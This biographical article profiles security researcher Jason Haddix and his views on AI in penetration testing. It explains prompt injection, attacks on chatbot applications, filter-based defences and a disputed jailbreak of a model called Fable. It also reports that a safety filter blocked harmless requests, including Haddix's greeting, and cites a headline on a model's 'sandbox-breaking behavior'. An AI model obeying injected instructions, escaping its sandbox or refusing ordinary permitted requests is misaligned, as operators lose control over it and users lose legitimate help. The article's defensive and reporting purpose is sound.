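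For about ten years, Haddix had done penetration tests on the side for BuddoBot, a friend's firm that worked mainly for the US government and military. The friend also wanted to sell to large companies and asked him to lead the attacking side. Haddix joined in January 2023 as CISO and "Hacker in Charge". He planned the firm's own security, wrote its method for red team jobs, hired engineers and did some of the hacking himself.

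He also tried to make the reports more useful to their recipients. He told Delinea that he wanted testers to provide part of the solution along with the list of flaws. For a badly written web application, that might be ready-made code to fix the problem. If the client had failed to notice the attack, the testers could supply search rules to detect it next time.

In that September interview, Haddix said he thought he had found "the perfect thing to make me happy". He left BuddoBot in December, after less than a year, and started his own company the next month.

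## Arcanum Information Security and the turn to AI security, 2024 to 2026

Running his own firm let Haddix go back to testing and teaching. Arcanum Information Security's GitHub profile lists penetration tests, red team engagements, AI security consulting and purple teaming, in which attackers work openly with the client's defenders. Haddix had long wanted testers to be better team players. A developer friend told him early in his career that his job was to kick over sandcastles all day. Haddix told AI Cyber Magazine in autumn 2025 that the friend was right and that the remark changed how he saw his work.

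One of Arcanum's courses teaches The Bug Hunter's Methodology. Another, Red Blue Purple AI, teaches security staff to use AI in their work, and Attacking AI teaches them to break into systems that contain it. In February 2026 Haddix was taking orders for a course on building "hack bots", AI programs that carry out parts of a test. In July, Haddix (2026) announced an updated set of 71 free AI security labs, which are practice systems that learners can attack legally. He also maintains a free classification of prompt injection attacks, which use text to make an AI model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. tl;dr sec's *Vulnerable MCP Labs, Pathfinding.cloud, Prompt Injection Taxonomy* featured the classification in early 2026.

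For most of Arcanum's first two years, he also worked part-time at Flare, a company that searches criminal markets and private forums for stolen passwords. Stackforce dates the job from February 2024 to November 2025, and also lists a shorter period as a part-time adviser to Bugcrowd. The Flare job suited him because he had spent a year telling audiences how Lapsus$ used stolen logins. His title was field CISO, which usually means advising customers and speaking for the product. Unsupervised Learning's podcast episode *A Conversation with Jason Haddix from Flare* (2024) calls him Flare's CISO, and its description opens with a link to Flare's sales page.

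His newsletter, Executive Offense, shows how his views on AI developed. It advertises his courses and has sponsors, including Maze, which sells AI agents that rank vulnerabilities. An agent is an AI model that carries out a series of steps itself, using other software. Haddix has a financial interest in persuading readers that AI matters to security, but he is often sceptical of what AI companies claim.

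### AI as a tool for testers

In spring 2024, Haddix said in PlexTrac's webinar *The New Artificial Intelligence* that he always kept AI tools open on his second monitor. He had broken his job into small parts and asked which AI could do. The first part he handed over was writing checks for vulnerability scanners. Once he understood how a flaw worked, he said, writing a new check with AI took two seconds.

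He also described how attackers could use the same technology. At DEF CON in 2023, two people he knew had demonstrated AI agents that gathered public information about Dave Kennedy, chief executive of the security firm TrustedSec, and wrote a phishing email tailored to him. Kennedy said he would probably have clicked on the link. Haddix suggested that companies add identity checks to sensitive steps, such as an agreed passphrase for certain transactions. He had built a bot that read a description of a business process and proposed where to add the checks.

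Red Blue Purple AI was due to start that May. In November 2024 he told DomainTools that AI can "scale your security people instead of replace them".

By autumn 2025, he was building a suite of agents based on his bug-hunting method. Each handled one kind of flaw and could look up old test reports, while another agent made sure they all completed their tasks. On one job, an agent that reads a site's JavaScript found an administrator's password reset page that the usual tools had missed. A human tester took over and got into the site. AI also cut part of his reconnaissance from days to minutes. A large company may have registered as many as 5,000 web addresses, most of which may be empty, and AI could sort them so that he no longer had to look at each one himself.

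Haddix told AI Cyber Magazine that he didn't expect AI to take over security jobs soon. He said that companies with completely autonomous systems made up about 0.1 percent of the field, and that most of the others would spend the next five years catching up. He didn't explain where the figure came from.

### Testing an application that contains AI

In machine learning, a red team tries to make a model produce bad output, such as biased remarks or instructions for something harmful. Haddix pointed out in the PlexTrac webinar that security people use the same term for breaking into an organisation. He calls his own work on AI products penetration testing because he examines the whole application, not only the model inside it.

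An airline's website might have a chatbot that can look up bookings and issue refunds. A machine-learning red team might try to get it to insult a passenger. Even if the chatbot stayed polite, an AI penetration tester would check whether one passenger can see another's booking, whether the chatbot can issue refunds it shouldn't, and whether the program that staff use to read the chat logs is out of date.

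*Attacking AI* (2025), OWASP's listing for a two-day course that November, advertises a seven-point method based on Arcanum's assessments in 2024 and 2025. The listing doesn't name the seven points, but Haddix has described much of the work elsewhere. Testers look for places where outside text can enter the system. They also target the company's written instructions to the model, which often contain the application's business rules, and the agents behind the chatbot, which may search the web or change a database. They check which customer records those agents can reach and examine the supporting software, such as logging tools.

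Many of the flaws he reports are old. He said the easiest flaw to find in customer chatbots is that they will look up anyone's account, not just the logged-in user's. His fifteen-minute website routine from 2015 included a check for much the same mistake. One client had copied a popular free chat interface and never updated it, leaving several known vulnerabilities in place. An experienced web tester would recognise both problems, though the chatbot gives attackers a new way to reach them.

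Haddix told AI Cyber Magazine that he had argued on Twitter with some developers from OWASP and from MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attack methods, because their lists of AI attacks didn't match what he saw when testing real sites. He may be right about customer chatbots, but MITRE's list also covers attacks on a model's training, which someone hired to test a finished website would rarely see. He still recommends OWASP's AI guides.

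### Three layers of defence

Haddix also teaches people how to protect these systems. In a video he summarised in Executive Offense's summer 2025 *Post Hacker Summer Camp Issue Pt 1*, he divided the defences into three layers: the web application, the AI model, and the data and tools the model uses.

The web application needs the same protections as any other. For example, the programs that display or store a chatbot's messages should treat them as untrusted. For the model, he recommends at least one input filter to block suspicious requests and another output filter to block answers unlike those the system is supposed to give. A company can also put filters between its agents, but each one slows the system slightly.

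The main protection for data and tools is to give each agent only the access it needs. This was Haddix's answer when AI Cyber Magazine asked what companies should worry about most. If the airline's chatbot can read only the logged-in passenger's booking, an attacker who gets past both filters still can't use it to read anyone else's.

Haddix emphasizes limits on access because he thinks the filters will sometimes fail. In *The Autonomous Offense Era*, published in Executive Offense in February 2026, he called prompt injection an architectural problem and said there was "no magic patch coming". A language model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's message as one run of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Haddix noted that OpenAI had said prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had supported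 that view. He had made a similar point in 2024, arguing that if a company trains a model on private data, someone will eventually extract it, whatever instructions the company gives the model.

He concluded that every company rushing to release AI agents is releasing vulnerable systems. That is probably true, but an attacker can do much less harm through an agent that can only read public web pages than through one that can read customers' messages and send email.

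### Mythos and the flaws nobody has time to fix

Haddix was more enthusiastic about AI as an attacker in the February newsletter. He declared that the era of autonomous testing had arrived, months after telling AI Cyber Magazine that autonomous systems were a tiny part of the field. The two statements are compatible, since good tools can exist for years before most companies use them, but his tone had changed. He praised XBOW's system for checking who could see whose data "the same way a human would". It had found access-control flaws that ordinary scanners miss.

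That spring, the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Mythos, which it said could find hundreds of flaws in software people had used for decades. It gave access only to a small group of companies, including Microsoft and Google. In *Security in a post-Mythos world*, published in Executive Offense in May, Haddix said he understood the decision but would have preferred a wider release, because the companies that got Mythos already had strong security and smaller ones had to wait. He compared the dispute to one in the early 2000s over Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attacks. But he accepted that Mythos posed a different risk, because it could find new flaws on demand, while Metasploit attacked known ones.

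Haddix argued that AI had solved a problem of scale in finding flaws in source code. Plenty of people had the skill to find them, but never enough to read all of Firefox or every driver in the Linux kernel. He thought AI was weaker at testing a running application, partly because it lacked information about what the owner meant to be public. One of his own agents had reported a critical flaw in a client's application, but when he checked, he found that the data was meant to be public.

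He also thought companies were exaggerating their results. The AI often had access to the source code, and many of the flaws it found were impossible to exploit or were in badly made, unimportant software. He told buyers to check these points before spending money. He had made some of these criticisms during a live discussion with a researcher from XBOW, which sells AI testing.

A month later he was more impressed, at least by his own agents. On the podcast Black Hills Information Security's *Talkin' Bout [Infosec] News* (2026), he said testers had thought they were assessing a good part of the internet, but "no, we were not". He said Arcanum's agents were finding very basic flaws because they could read every line of a site's code, while he would miss some of it. The week before, he said, they had found a serious flaw that had been in a client's system for about six years, despite tests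 by all the top firms. He didn't name the client, so outsiders can't check this.

Finding more flaws only helps if someone fixes them. Haddix discussed this problem in the May newsletter under the heading "The Part Nobody Is Talking About", though others had already raised it. In March, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) reported the same warning from three prominent security leaders. In April, Bugcrowd's founder, Ellis (2026), wrote in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* that an attacker's AI doesn't have to wait for a committee to approve a change or a budget.

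Haddix said companies are slowed down by having to decide how urgent a flaw is, find out who owns the affected system and which other machines run the same software, write a patch, and make sure it doesn't break anything. He guessed that there would be ten times as many findings, and advised companies to split this work into small steps and see which ones AI could do.

He had seen one such scheme work at several organisations. Staff planning a new product describe it to an AI model, which scores its risk from 1 to 10 using criteria the security team has written. The team studies anything that scores 7 or more and leaves the rest for a routine check later. This saves time, but if the model wrongly scores a dangerous product at 5, a person may not look at it for a long time.

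### The ban on Fable

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with stronger safeguards, to the public. Three days later it withdrew access to both models because of a US government order. According to Executive Offense's *FireSideChats*, researchers at Amazon had reported a "jailbreak" of Fable (a prompt that gets a model to do something its maker has tried to prevent), and the government responded with export controls that barred non-US citizens from using the models. A host of the Black Hills podcast said Anthropic had no way to check every user's citizenship.

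Haddix, who belongs to a jailbreaking team, said on the podcast that Amazon's result didn't count as a jailbreak. He said the researchers had given the model flawed code and it had found the flaws. Defenders ask for this every day. But his objection is mostly to the word "jailbreak". A model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and a month earlier he had called this a new kind of risk.

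He had a better argument from his own experience. A real jailbreak for Fable had been going around that week, he said, but a separate filter ended the conversation after two replies, and he saw nobody get further. The filter, a kind he recommends to clients, seems to have worked, though he could speak only for the attempts he knew about. It also blocked harmless requests, including his hello to the model, because the model's saved notes described him as a penetration tester.

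His team used the new model for a few days before the ban, and Haddix said it "didn't blow me away". They ran it on a company's systems that they had already tested with older models. It missed two critical flaws and found one new one. The comparison favored the older models, because they had found the flaws on the known list and so couldn't have missed any of them. The test also covered only one target, and Haddix hadn't had time to try the model on source code, where he said it scored very highly in published tests.

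His trial soon went out of date, as Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 by November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the new Fable blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic said its safeguards were as strong as before.

Haddix's newsletter summary of the ban says that jailbreaks cannot be prevented completely and that free models such as GLM 5.2 were getting close to the paid ones. If so, restricting one company's models would delay attackers less and less, while defenders who relied on those models would lose them at once.

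### Bug bounties and beginners

Maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty at the start of February 2026 because AI-written reports were wasting their time. Haddix called this "a canary in the coal mine" in his newsletter. He told hunters that anyone submitting AI reports without checking them was part of the problem. On the podcast in June, he said companies would need AI to sort the reports, with people checking its decisions. He used to run this sorting work, known as triage, at Bugcrowd, and he expects the need for AI to create jobs for people who can build such systems.

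He also had some sympathy for researchers who annoy software makers. He said a hunter who reports a major flaw may wait nine months for a fix and get very little money, so some report it separately to every company that uses the software and runs a bounty. He didn't blame them, though he opposed publishing a flaw without giving the maker even a week. He was especially critical of Microsoft, which he said had rejected many good reports over the previous year.

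John Strand, one of the podcast's hosts, had met a software vendor who hoped AI would put bounty hunters out of work. Haddix predicted instead that "the rich are gonna get richer," because top hunters were combining AI with methods they had never published. He mentioned one who had made $500,000 from Google's bounty programme this way and then started a company. His examples are successes, mostly from people he knows, and don't show what happened to the average hunter. He admitted that beginners were worse off, since AI finds the easy flaws quickly and more of their reports turn out to be duplicates, and said he had no solution.

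Arcanum also keeps some of its best techniques private. In 2015 Haddix put his research on GitHub for anyone to use. By 2026, he said, his courses and videos covered much of the firm's method, but Arcanum had never released some of the deepest tricks it had written into its agents. He hoped that hunters' private methods wouldn't end up in the data used to train AI models. Secrecy makes sense for a firm that competes with other users of the same models, but it means a beginner can no longer learn everything Haddix does from his slides.

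In the autumn of 2025, Haddix doubted that AI would soon affect junior testers' jobs. By May 2026, he wrote that AI would take over many of the simple findings juniors used to learn from, and that employers would expect more of new recruits. He urged senior testers not to use AI as an excuse to stop mentoring, and called for programmes in which juniors work beside experienced people and see how they guide the AI.

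His model for this is WhiteHat, a website security company that used to hire interns out of college to check its scanner's results. They learned one kind of flaw at a time, with help from senior staff, until they had covered all 17. Haddix plans to expand Arcanum in a similar way, with AI agents doing some of the teaching. When Strand pointed out that Haddix had always been selective about the juniors he hired, Haddix agreed and said he looks for work ethic more than technical skill. Bug bounties are open to anyone who wants to try, and a few apprenticeships at a small firm won't replace that.
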